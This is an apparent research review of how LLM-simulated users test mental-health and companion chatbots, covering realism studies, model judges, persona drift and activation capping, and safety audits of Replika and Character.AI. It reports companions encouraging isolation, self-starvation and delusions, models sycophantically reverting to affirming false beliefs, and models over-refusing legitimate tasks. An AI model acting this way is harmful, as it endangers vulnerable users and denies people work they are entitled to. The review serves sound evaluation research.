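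In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted for about half an hour with SimClient, a version of GPT-4o playing someone in distress. Seven recognized its worries about school, the future and loneliness from their own work. Four thought it expressed them too fluently, and one said, "Real people don't speak in paragraphs". SimClient's messages were also about the same length whether the supporter wrote a lot or a little.

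Six mental health professionals then each watched recordings of two of the sessions. Most thought SimClient's messages were too polished, and several thought SimClient was too easy to calm. One objected that a distressed client would not become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. In one session, SimClient asked the supporter how they were doing, which two professionals interpreted as people-pleasing that hid the distress.

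Supporters and professionals hardly agreed about which sessions were realistic. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.18, although this figure is very uncertain because there were only 12 sessions. The supporter gave the higher rating in eight of them, and in one session gave SimClient the top score of 7 while the professional gave it 3. A developer who had asked only the supporters would have concluded that the simulation was fairly good.

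Counselors had a similar complaint about SimPatient, which simulates a patient who drinks too much. In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) asked 18 professional and student counselors to hold three ten-minute sessions with it. The counselors rated the changes in its state of mind as realistic (7.9 out of 10 on average), but several wanted more resistance and ambivalence. One student said that real patients relapse far more often. Another found it machine-like when it failed to lie convincingly about what it had done between sessions. Real patients commonly lie about their drinking, so testing a chatbot with a simulated user that can't do this will make the chatbot seem better informed than it would be in practice.

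Simulated patients told to resist can resist too much. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 94 novice counselors talked to three GPT-4o patients that experienced counselors had helped design. The patients' instructions included doubting encouragement and being reluctant to open up. At least 88 of the 94 novices rated each patient as authentic, with averages above 6 out of 7. Yet one participant complained that a patient was "in a loop", politely refusing every suggestion. The participant said real people would call the third or fourth suggestion a good idea just to end the discussion.

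That remark complicates the complaints about SimClient, because agreement can be realistic if the person is agreeing in order to be left alone. One of the professionals suspected that a peer supporter had mistaken SimClient's agreement for progress. Someone who agreed only to end the discussion will probably have done nothing by the next session, but most simulations cover a single session and so can't reveal this.

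The trial also suggests that a simulated patient's unrealistic reactions can change how people talk to it. Half the novices practiced with a simulated patient alone, and half also received automated feedback. Among those who got no feedback, the share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points, and the share containing poor suggestions fell by 5.9 points. Louie and colleagues think the novices learned to do less of both because the patients resisted suggestions and reacted the same way whether or not they were shown empathy. The last patient was also less open about its feelings, which may explain part of the fall in empathy, and the trial had no group that practiced without AI. If Louie and colleagues are right, training a chatbot on conversations with such patients could make it less empathetic.

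The novices all had less than a year of counseling experience, so their high ratings are weak evidence that the simulated patients were realistic. The participant who noticed the loop had worked with substance users.

### Model judges and human judges

Developers who generate thousands of conversations can't have a clinician read them all, so they often use a language model to judge whether the simulated user is realistic. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a judge agrees with people.

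PatientAct, a simulated therapy client, reveals more as its trust in the therapist grows. Each fact about the client has a trust threshold, so poor sleep may come up early and a childhood rejection much later. Before each reply, the program chooses an emotional reaction to the therapist's last message and then a behavior. If the therapist asks about something the client isn't ready to share, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back.

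Sabour and colleagues tested PatientAct and three earlier simulators in the same 40 situations, with the same simulated therapist. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 conversations on a five-point scale. People with a background in psychology, who didn't know which simulator they were reading, rated half of them. The table gives GPT-5.4's average first and the human average second. The last row shows a version of PatientAct that writes its reply without first choosing a reaction and a behavior.

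| Simulator | Pace of disclosure | Quality of resistance | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 4.60 / 3.65 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.60 / 3.52 |
| AnnaAgent | 4.05 / 3.50 | 2.92 / 3.08 | 3.23 / 3.37 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.33 / 3.05 | 3.83 / 3.15 | 3.17 / 2.83 |
| PatientAct | 4.42 / 4.15 | 3.25 / 3.82 | 3.85 / 4.15 |
| PatientAct, direct replies | 4.75 / 3.75 | 3.45 / 2.98 | 3.92 / 3.55 |

People preferred the full version of PatientAct on every measure, including two not in the table, while the judge preferred the version with direct replies on every measure. A developer who relied on the judge would have removed the step that made the client more realistic to human readers. The judge also gave Patient-Ψ the best score for pace of disclosure among the original four simulators. But in an example that Sabour and colleagues quote, Patient-Ψ's client had described the central problem in her relationship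 by the fourth turn.

Across the five measures, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.37. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the judge, GPT-5.4, gives higher ratings to text written the way language models normally write, since it and GPT-4o, which played the clients, both come from OpenAI. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any judge could match them.

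The human ratings are also limited because nobody compared these clients with real ones. The raters gave PatientAct's written client profiles 4.2 out of 5 for diversity, but each rater had read only 12 profiles. In *The Average Patient*, the simulated patients' sameness became obvious only when researchers compared many of them with real people who had the same score.

### Mild manner, complete symptoms

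The counselors' complaints suggest that simulated patients are too well, while the questionnaire results suggest that they are too ill. Both can be right because the complaints concern how the patients talk and the questionnaires concern their symptoms. A simulated patient can have every symptom of depression and still describe them in tidy paragraphs, thank the listener and cheer up in ten minutes. A real patient may have fewer symptoms, sleeping well for instance, and yet refuse to discuss more than one subject.

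Suppose Marian's card says only that she is moderately depressed. The simulated Marian would probably have lost her appetite, her concentration and her interest in everything, and would say so pleasantly when asked. The real Marian may eat well, follow the news and be short with anyone who asks how she is coping. Rewriting the card to make the simulated Marian more depressed would not help, since she already has all the symptoms. Telling her to be curt would make her manner more realistic, but the test still couldn't catch a chatbot that assumes symptoms a real patient may not have.

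Simulated patients can be made more emotional without becoming more realistic. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) simulated cancer patients who had just received a poor prognosis. Patients played by GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary persona card scored 2.0 out of 5 for loss of emotional control. When a second model directed their emotions turn by turn, the score rose to 3.5. This fits the complaint that simulated patients are too composed. But the model judge scored how strongly the emotion appeared, and the study had no real patients for comparison, so the directed patients might have been overacting.

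### From patients to companion users

The inequality holds for any simulated user, so the information budget applies to companion users as well as patients. If a developer writes four cards describing attachment to a chatbot, from slight to severe, the choice of card contributes at most two bits. Conversations can vary by chance more than nine questionnaire answers can, but all of that variation can be in the wording. Fifty simulated Marians might each ask for a different soup and then grow attached at the same rate. PRISM-X found sameness in chats about wellbeing, which suggests that this is a real risk.

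The size of the gap is less likely to carry over to companion chats. A questionnaire covers every symptom, as did the scripted interviews, but a companion chatbot may never ask about sleep or appetite. Many of Marian's surplus symptoms would then never come up, and the gap would depend on which ones she mentions without being asked. Wang and colleagues found that simulated users volunteer their depression far more often than counseling clients do, but none of the patient studies measures this in casual chat.

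Counselors' opinions about manner may apply even less well to companion users. A counselor is usually trying to help a client change, and "resistance" means resisting that change. Nobody is trying to change most companion users, and they are difficult in other ways, such as ignoring a message or insulting the chatbot for asking their name. Counselors also judge realism by the clients they have met. One professional thought SimClient was unrealistically forward for asking "Can you help?", but a chatbot user might well start that way.

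The most useful idea to borrow from patient simulation is to give each simulated user one real person's combination of questionnaire answers instead of a label such as "lonely". Depression scores don't measure attachment to a chatbot, so testers would need answers to questionnaires about loneliness, attachment and how people use companion apps. Deng and colleagues' diary study paired questionnaire scores with recorded chats, so researchers can gather this kind of data, at least on a small scale. Using real answers should make the simulated users more varied at the start of a test, but it wouldn't give the model information about how each user changes over three weeks with a companion.

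For role-play, the tester would also have to decide how much Tam should resemble Joel, because a real person's answers would describe only Joel.

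## Safety tests that use simulated users

The strongest argument for using simulated users is that they make chatbots fail, even though they may be too polite, too forthcoming and too much alike. If a chatbot tells a simulated widow that she doesn't need anyone else, developers learn that it can say this and should act before a real widow reads it. They can repeat the test with every new model without exposing real people to the failures. Realism matters less for finding failures, but it matters a great deal when studies report how often chatbots fail and rank them by the result, as most studies that provoke failures do.

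### Drift away from the assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its developers trained it to play, usually a helpful assistant. They compared emotional conversations with ordinary ones and examined what happened inside the models.

As a language model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and then as themselves. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated a difference:

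v = average activations as the default assistant − average activations over all the roles

This difference, v, is the Assistant Axis. The researchers measure how assistant-like a reply is by taking its average activations, h, multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v, and adding up the products. The total, written ⟨h, v⟩, is high when the model is close to its usual character and falls as it drifts away.

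GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 then played users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges, based on five personas with 20 topics each. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, so one simulator's habits can't explain it. The result is also some evidence that failures cluster in emotional conversations, because this test included coding for comparison, which few simulated tests do.

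The content of the simulated user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the model's next reply was, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability, such as one about hands shaking in a pottery class, were followed by replies far from the assistant character, while requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model close to it. In another example, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in insider tips. A run of ordinary questions moved it back toward the assistant character, and it then refused half the time to help with a fake passport. A real Marian, who asks about soup between remarks about her husband, may therefore keep a model closer to the assistant character than a simulated Marian who talks only about grief.

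Drift from the assistant character isn't harmful in itself. When Lu and colleagues put Qwen into various roles and then made harmful requests, its distance from the assistant character correlated only moderately with how often it complied (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen was more likely to comply as the demon. The measure would be hard to use on companion apps or role-play, where the chatbot is supposed to be someone else and even its first line as Captain Reyes would score as drift.

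In one conversation that went badly, a person or a model (the researchers used both for their case studies) played someone who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a listener who would always be there. When the user proposed going off-grid, Qwen offered to "walk with you there", and when the user resolved never to talk to anyone else, it promised to stay forever. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. In a similar conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind.

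Lu and colleagues then used the same conversations to test a remedy called activation capping. They set a minimum, τ, for the assistant score and applied this formula at several layers:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the score is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds back enough of v to raise the score to τ. With capping, Qwen still comforted the isolated user but suggested contact with other people. In a separate test with prompts designed to make models misbehave, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests.

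The replayed conversations reused the original user messages word for word, so the user kept withdrawing from everyone even after Qwen suggested otherwise. The replay can't show whether a person would have taken the suggestion. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations are probably not fully realistic and recommend repeating the study with people. The three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

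### Vulnerable users on Replika and Character.AI

Those models were tested without a companion character or app. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested real companion apps with software that typed messages into them through a web browser. They wrote nine persona cards: a man and a woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder), and one man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible version of each card. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played all nine personas.

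Each simulated user first made small talk with Replika for 40 exchanges, since companion apps can behave differently with a new account. It then went through nine of the 25 scenarios, each limited to 15 exchanges. Four were specific to its condition, and the other five were the same for every simulated user. GPT-5 labeled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, the figure was 35.7% of 1,586 replies.

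These figures are shares of replies, not of conversations, so they aren't comparable with unsafe rates. The Replika total also includes the harmless small talk. If the scenarios were equally long, their rates would average about 18%. GPT-5's labels add more uncertainty. They matched a human's on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if 15% of those replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have been right 85% of the time.

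The differences between scenarios are more useful than the totals:

| Scenario on Replika | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for eating | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder: pledging to restrict food | 56.2% |
| Post-traumatic stress: drinking or drug use | 56.2% |
| All personas: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: withdrawing from people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
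| Depression: passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0.0% |
| Anxiety: all four specific scenarios | 0.0% |

Replika gave no harmful replies to active suicidal thoughts, but 47% of its replies to a depressed user who was withdrawing from people were harmful. One was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A tester who checked only the replies to suicidal thoughts would have concluded that Replika handled depression well. Each rate for a clinical condition comes from just two simulated people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

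Most of the harm came from agreeing with the user. Juneja and Lomidze classed 91% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, and 72% of these replies were harmful when the simulated user had stated a risky intention. When a user with an eating disorder asked for help eating nothing the next day, Replika promised its support "no matter what".

That request was unusually direct. In one message, the user said how guilty they felt about eating, what they planned to do and what they wanted from the chatbot. Real users may be slower to ask, and Replika may respond differently to a hint. The software also made indirect messages less likely. A second program, PACE, scored every message for its fit with the persona card, the scenario and the recent conversation, and had Gemini rewrite the ones that scored too low, about a quarter of them. If a simulated Marian had changed the subject from loneliness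 to soup, PACE might have had her message rewritten for being off topic. Human reviewers mostly agreed with PACE, but they too judged messages against the card.

Juneja and Lomidze also gave the simulated users psychiatric questionnaires, and every simulated user scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition. This shows that the cards had an effect, but the users may still have been unrealistic, since *The Average Patient* found that simulated patients report far too many symptoms.

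### Longer conversations

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length with many more simulated users. The researchers combined 1,300 persona cards with matching companion characters and scenarios, covering 13 kinds of harm such as control, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. Ten models played the companions. For each card, the researchers generated separate conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges. The average unsafe rate rose from 9.80% with one exchange to 19.71% with three, 25.08% with five and 28.14% with seven.

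Single-message tests clearly miss a lot, but a chatbot is more likely to give an unsafe reply in seven exchanges than in one, even if its replies never get worse. If each reply independently had a 9.80% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-exchange conversations would contain an unsafe reply, far more than the 28% Liao and colleagues found.

The timing of the first unsafe reply is better evidence of whether the chatbots deteriorated. Of the seven-exchange conversations that failed, 16% failed at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. New failures became rarer toward the end, although most conversations were still safe then. The more fragile combinations of chatbot and scenario had probably failed already. These results are a good reason to test beyond the first reply, but they aren't evidence that companions become more dangerous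 as a conversation goes on.

The figures also suggest that the simulated user opened more gently when it had more messages to come. Of the seven-exchange conversations, 28.14% failed, and 16% of those failed at the first reply, or about 4.6% of the total. That is half the failure rate in the one-exchange test, where the chatbots were equally unprepared. Alternatively, the judge may have cited only the clearest failure in a longer conversation.

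404 Media describes a study in which several chatbots talked to a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. The newest GPT model and Claude were the safest, while Grok and Gemini performed worst. The models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on.

Seven exchanges are still very few for a companion. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30-day relationships with up to seven exchanges a day. Their simulated users ranged from small children to 29-year-olds and had low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability. Six models played the companions, and a judge scored the safety of each day's conversation from 0 to 4.

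Shen and colleagues make the most serious attempt to simulate a user whom the chatbot can change. Each simulated user has psychological variables, such as separation anxiety or craving for attachment, with values between 0 and 1. At the end of each simulated day, a language model reads the conversation and adjusts every variable by at most 0.2. Another turns the new values into an inner monologue, which the model playing the user receives the next morning along with three relevant memories. A simulated Marian could start out reserved and become attached by the third week. However, a language model decides how much each conversation changes her, and they don't calibrate those changes against real people.

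The study reports that short tests overestimate safety and that risk estimates become stable only after about 140 exchanges, or 20 days. The evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the study measures safety. It counts a trial as maintaining its safety on a given day if its average score so far is at least as high as its first-day score, so every trial passes on day 1 by definition. By day 30, only 37.5% to 55.6% of trials still passed, depending on the model.

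A chatbot that never changed could produce a similar curve. Suppose it has a 90% chance of scoring 4 each day and a 10% chance of scoring 3. Most trials would then start with a 4, and in those trials the average would fall below 4 after the first 3 and never return to it. By day 20, 86% of them would have failed the criterion and the curve would be flattening out, although the chatbot was as safe as on day 1. Some of the decline Shen and colleagues found may be real, but comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would provide much better evidence for it.

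Their finding about vulnerability doesn't depend on that curve. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones. When simulated teenagers tested the limits of intimacy, all six models did worst with the moderately vulnerable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers protections that subtler signs don't. This explanation is consistent with Juneja and Lomidze's results for depression and with the worry that simulated users who announce their distress make the test too easy.

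### Changing who plays the user

The unsafe rates in CompanionSafe depend heavily on which model plays the user. Before the full test, Liao and colleagues tried four models as simulated users on a tenth of the settings, against three target models, and kept the cards, scenarios and judge the same. The table gives these rates.

| Model playing the user | Target: GPT-4o mini | Target: GPT-5.6 Luna | Target: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Overall |
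|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.54% | 0.00% | 3.85% | 5.13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.08% | 6.92% | 6.20% | 12.08% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.72% | 1.54% | 7.69% | 15.21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.09% | 3.10% | 6.98% | 18.65% |

The overall rate was more than three times as high when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user as when GPT-4o mini did. When GPT-4o mini was the target, the rate ranged from 12% to 46%. GPT-4o mini was the least safe of the three targets with all four simulators, so a large difference between chatbots can remain when the simulator changes.

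Small differences between chatbots may not hold up when a different model plays the user. With Gemini 3.8 Flash playing the user, GPT-5.6 Luna failed less than half as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash (3.10% against 6.98%), but with Luna playing the user, Luna failed slightly more often (6.92% against 6.20%). Each percentage in the table comes from about 130 conversations, so the first comparison is 4 failures against 9 and the second is 9 against 8. Even the larger of these gaps could easily be due to chance.

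Luna was also safer under the other two simulators. In the full test, its average unsafe rate was 3.80%, compared with 6.70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test included more than 5,000 conversations per model, so the difference isn't noise. But Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user in all of them, and a larger sample can't show whether another simulator would have produced the same ranking.

Liao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash as the simulated user because it provoked the most failures overall. They also told it which harm to look for and to apply pressure, while the target models received no hint of the test. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it means the 28.14% result doesn't estimate the share of real companion chats that turn harmful. The choice also depended on GPT-4o mini, the oldest target and the only one against which Gemini 3.8 Flash was far ahead. Against the two newer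 targets together, Luna provoked 17 failures and Gemini 3.8 Flash 13.

Shen and colleagues used different models to simulate users of different ages, after experts had screened the models for age-appropriate language and behavior. GPT-4o played the youngest children and the young adults, Qwen-Max the 7- to 13-year-olds, and Llama 4 Maverick the teenagers. This may have made each age group more convincing, but it also makes the groups hard to compare. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests are most likely to overestimate safety for adolescents. Llama played only the teenagers, so this result could come from the model, the users' age, or the companion character, which also differed between groups.

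### Refusals and filters

Language models asked to play the user sometimes refuse to voice someone who wants to starve or hurt themselves, or break character to recommend a helpline. Juneja and Lomidze compared seven models on how well each fitted the persona card and whether it could keep up a risky conversation without refusals or disclaimers. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best on both. The test requires a model that will continue the conversation, but continuing doesn't mean that the model plays a suicidal person well.

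Safety filters can also end conversations early. In CompanionSafe, the filter on Gemini 3.8 Flash cut off 819 of 52,000 conversations (1.58%), which Liao and colleagues excluded from the unsafe rates. The share cut off rose with length, from 0.9% of conversations with one exchange to 2.0% of those with seven.

The filter hardly affects the average, but it could matter for the safest models. GPT-5.6 Luna's unsafe rate was 3.80%, and the filter removed 71 of its 5,200 conversations. In the worst case, Luna would have failed in all 71, and its true rate would be about 5.1%, a third higher. The removed conversations were probably among the more extreme ones, because the filter targets those, so Luna might have failed in them more often than in the rest.

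A simulator that plays the user but softens what the card specifies would leave no trace, unlike a refusal or a filter, and its conversations would count as passes. As the simulated user, GPT-4o mini provoked no failures in 130 conversations with Luna. It may have played a gentle user, been reluctant to follow the card, or played the role poorly, and the unsafe rate doesn't distinguish between these.

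### Making simulated users more lifelike

Some testers have tried to correct the more obvious faults. *VERA-MH* tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In its early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks, like stage directions. They exchanged long pleasantries before getting to the point and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers instructed the simulated users to match their language and tone to the persona, which made their messages shorter, and to leave if the chatbot no longer seemed useful. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

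Instructing simulated users to leave when the answers stop helping is better than having them stay until the turn limit, but it also restricts what the test can find. If a simulated user leaves an unhelpful chatbot after five messages, testers won't see what the chatbot writes after 25. Some real users stay with a chatbot that does them no good because they have nobody else to talk to, and this instruction would make them hard to simulate.

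VERA-MH has 100 personas, up from ten: 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten with no risk. The no-risk personas are a useful control, because without them a chatbot that treated everyone as suicidal would look very safe. The developers assigned other characteristics, such as isolation, financial stress and access to care, at random and independently of one another, and clinicians checked the resulting list. But these characteristics tend to occur together in real life, so the personas may vary in ways that real people at risk do not. Adding random noise to simulated patients' symptoms creates the same problem.

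The safety scores are fairly consistent. A model judge answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no, and agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That agreement concerns the chatbot's replies, and the developers call for a separate study of how realistic the simulated users are.

CompanionSafe offers an indirect check on how realistic its simulated conversations are. Liao and colleagues trained a detector, CompanionGuard, on failures from those conversations and then tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of unsafe replies it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The detector scored 77 on simulated conversations it hadn't seen, 59 on the Replika snippets in AICompanionBench and 42 on CompanionHarm, another set of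 real companion conversations.

Before this training, the same model scored 30 and 27 on the two real collections with the same safety rules in its instructions. Training on simulated failures improved those scores, so the simulated failures have something in common with real ones. The lower scores on real conversations suggest that the resemblance is limited, though the collections also differ in how people selected and labeled the conversations, which would lower the scores even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic.

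### Reinforcing delusions

Tests for delusional spirals depend on the simulated user more than most safety tests do, because the user must maintain a false belief while the chatbot responds to it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) investigated why chatbots go along with such users. Most experiments used Claude Haiku 5.5, and some used DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen.

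The models affirmed delusional claims during a conversation but correctly criticized the same claims when Luthra presented them separately, so they evidently had the knowledge to object. Luthra then interrupted some conversations by telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asking it to assess itself. Each interruption led the model to disagree explicitly, but within a few turns the simulated user had returned to the original claims and the model was affirming them again.

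A test that sends a chatbot only one delusional claim, or that stops as soon as the chatbot objects, would therefore overstate how safe the chatbot is. Luthra suspects, but hasn't tested, that the model's earlier agreement influences it more than a brief correction does. This idea is consistent with Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots' earlier messages strongly influence their later ones.

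The relapse also required a user who carried on despite the disagreement. Some real users would do the same, but others might be shaken by it or leave. If testers instruct the simulated user to persist in its belief, as in Huang's study, they decide in advance how it responds to being challenged.

In a small sample from one model, Luthra also found that removing the emotional and existential content from the user's messages had no clear effect. If that held more widely, distress would not explain why these conversations go wrong, and a calm user with a theory about prime numbers would test a model just as well. In another small comparison, the model was more critical when the other party was an AI agent instead of a person. A target model that recognized its user as software might therefore be more careful than it would be with a human.

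### Which sessions the tests cover

These tests are also relevant to the claim that emotional, companion and role-play sessions are underrepresented. The table shows which kinds of session each test includes and how long its conversations can be. Papers don't always make clear whether a turn is one message or an exchange, so a limit given in turns may allow half as many messages as it appears to.

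| Test | Kinds of session | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Distress, philosophy, coding, writing | 15 exchanges |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Distress and companion, with two sexual role-play scenarios | 15 exchanges per scenario, after 40 of small talk |
| CompanionSafe | Companion, sometimes with distress | 7 exchanges |
| *VERA-MH* | Distress (suicide risk) | 30 turns |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | Delusion and conspiracy | 20 turns |
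| Shen and colleagues | Companion, ages 3 to 29 | 7 exchanges a day for 30 days |

Distress and companion sessions are no longer missing from safety tests. Several tests consist almost entirely of them, and the share of suicidal users is far larger in VERA-MH than on any chatbot. The claim that such sessions are missing is more plausible for general safety tests. Liao and colleagues point out that the best-known ones focus on general harms and include little on relationship harms, such as manipulation or control. Good results on general harms don't guarantee good results on relationship harms. In CompanionSafe, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest unsafe rate of the ten models but failed 27% of the time on infidelity, where a companion claims romantic feelings for somebody else.

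The specialized tests can also miss problems that occur together. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on mental health mostly measured general therapeutic quality or whether a chatbot could recognize a crisis in a single message. That work left unclear how chatbots respond to someone whose distress is tied to a delusion. Testing separately for suicide risk and delusions doesn't show how a chatbot responds to a person who has both, as some of the 19 harmed users did.

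Length is a clearer problem. A limit of 15 exchanges is about as long as the typical donated Replika transcript, but it is too short to reproduce the conversations of hundreds or thousands of messages in which some people came to harm. Only Shen and colleagues simulate someone who comes back day after day. Juneja and Lomidze partly simulate this, because their simulated users kept the same account from one scenario to the next and Replika could retain what they had told it. VERA-MH starts every conversation from scratch.

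Many tests also leave out part of the product. VERA-MH connects directly to the model, so it can't account for pop-up warnings or a human who steps in. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares a direct connection to ChatGPT with the chat interface that people use, in 56 conversations graded by two research assistants and GPT-5, and notes that researchers almost never test the interface. Juneja and Lomidze had to test companion apps through their chat interfaces because most of the apps offer no direct connection.

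Shared fiction is the largest gap in these tests. Both role-play scenarios in Juneja and Lomidze's audit are sexual, and in one of them, on risky role-play, nearly half the replies were harmful. In CompanionSafe the chatbot plays a character, but the simulated user speaks as a person with their own life and problems. None of the six tests has a user who, like Joel, writes a character's lines, edits the chatbot's replies and steps out of the story to redirect it.

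## Explanations for the gap

Adding Joel to a safety test would take more than a new persona card, because a language model would still have to write his messages, and models have trouble writing even Marian's. There are five plausible explanations. Three concern the models: training as assistants gives them the wrong manner, safety training may limit what they will say, and they lose their role as a conversation goes on. Better models or prompts could fix these problems. Fixing the other two would require new data. Researchers have few intimate conversations for a simulator to learn from. They also don't know how much a real user changes in response to a chatbot, whereas a persona card stays the same.

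### The assistant's manner

A language model starts out as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to be an assistant by rewarding complete, orderly and agreeable replies. Testers use a persona card to tell this assistant to play the user, but the card's few sentences of instructions have to counteract a habit the model learned in training.

The chat format makes it harder for a model to play the user. Each message is labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and the model has learned to write the assistant's. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 stayed in the user's role better with the labels swapped, so that the simulator's own messages were labelled as the assistant's. Gemma 3 did better with the original labels, but it began every message with "Okay", which the researchers had to delete automatically.

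Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how easily a model playing the user slips back into an assistant's habits. In 2,000 conversations, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A user who had asked because they didn't know could hardly give one. When GPT-4o wrote the user's next message, it offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for UserLM, which the researchers trained on real users' messages. In another test, the chatbot suggested changing the subject. GPT-4o abandoned its question in 29% of conversations and UserLM in 5%.

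If simulated users are unrealistic because they keep an assistant's manner, the fault should appear in every kind of conversation, and better assistants should not make better simulated users. The evidence supports both predictions. Simulated airline customers are too polite and forthcoming, and so are simulated twins discussing their wellbeing. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on only two of the six measures that Naous and colleagues used. They also found that user simulators trained from assistants did worse than those trained from base models, and that the larger of two Llama assistants was the worse starting point. These models are old, but GPT-5.6 Sol has difficulty passing as human, which suggests that progress in assistants hasn't solved the problem.

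Prompts alone don't seem to close the gap either. Naous and colleagues told the assistants to be brief, spread information over several messages and make occasional typos. A program that detects AI-written text still rated their messages, on average, 0% to 3% likely to be human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM's messages and 90% for real people's.

This explanation accounts for a general gap, but not for a larger one in emotional conversations. Those conversations might make a simulator act even more like an assistant, because it has to play someone who needs help when it has learned to give help. If the chatbot told Marian that it didn't know what to say about her husband, a simulated Marian might start reassuring the chatbot. SimClient did something similar when it asked a peer supporter how they were doing. Naous and colleagues' role test used only general-knowledge questions, so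 a stronger effect in emotional conversations is plausible but untested.

### Limits on what a simulator will voice

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or soften some kinds of content, and the model may keep doing so when it plays a user. That would explain why some simulators refuse to voice despair. Others may soften it without anyone noticing.

Safety training has made some models refuse legitimate tasks. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked several models to classify toxic messages, a task that helps keep people safe. The chat version of Llama 2 refused nearly every time, and Claude 2 sometimes refused. But those models are three years old, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when harmful text has a legitimate purpose.

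This explanation predicts a gap confined to subjects such as suicide, sex and abuse, but researchers have found a much wider one. PRISM-X found its largest mismatch in conversations about wellbeing, most of which would not trigger a safety filter. Models also readily report suicidal thoughts on questionnaires, and in *The Average Patient* they did so more often than real people with the same depression scores. Safety training could still affect how a simulated user expresses those thoughts. Real people may mention them jokingly, angrily or in passing while asking about something else, and may not want help.

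UserLM could help test whether safety training contributes to the gap. Naous and colleagues say that its base model has probably had no safety training, so it may produce toxic language more readily than an assistant would. But if UserLM voiced despair more convincingly, its training on real messages could equally be the reason. A fair test would give the same persona card to two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and compare both with what real people write. The evidence so far is indirect, so the safety-training explanation is plausible but not established.

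If this explanation is correct, it applies mainly to sessions with distressed users and to sexual or violent role-play, and hardly at all to a lonely person asking for a recipe. The problem would also be fairly easy to fix, since a developer testing its own chatbot could use a less restricted model to play the user.

### Losing the role

Lu and colleagues studied how chatbots drift away from the assistant character. A simulated user can also drift from its persona card, and in a long test both may happen at once. One suspected cause of the simulated user's drift is that the card comes at the start of a growing text, so it influences each new message less. Another is sycophancy, which may pull the model toward whatever response seems socially expected.

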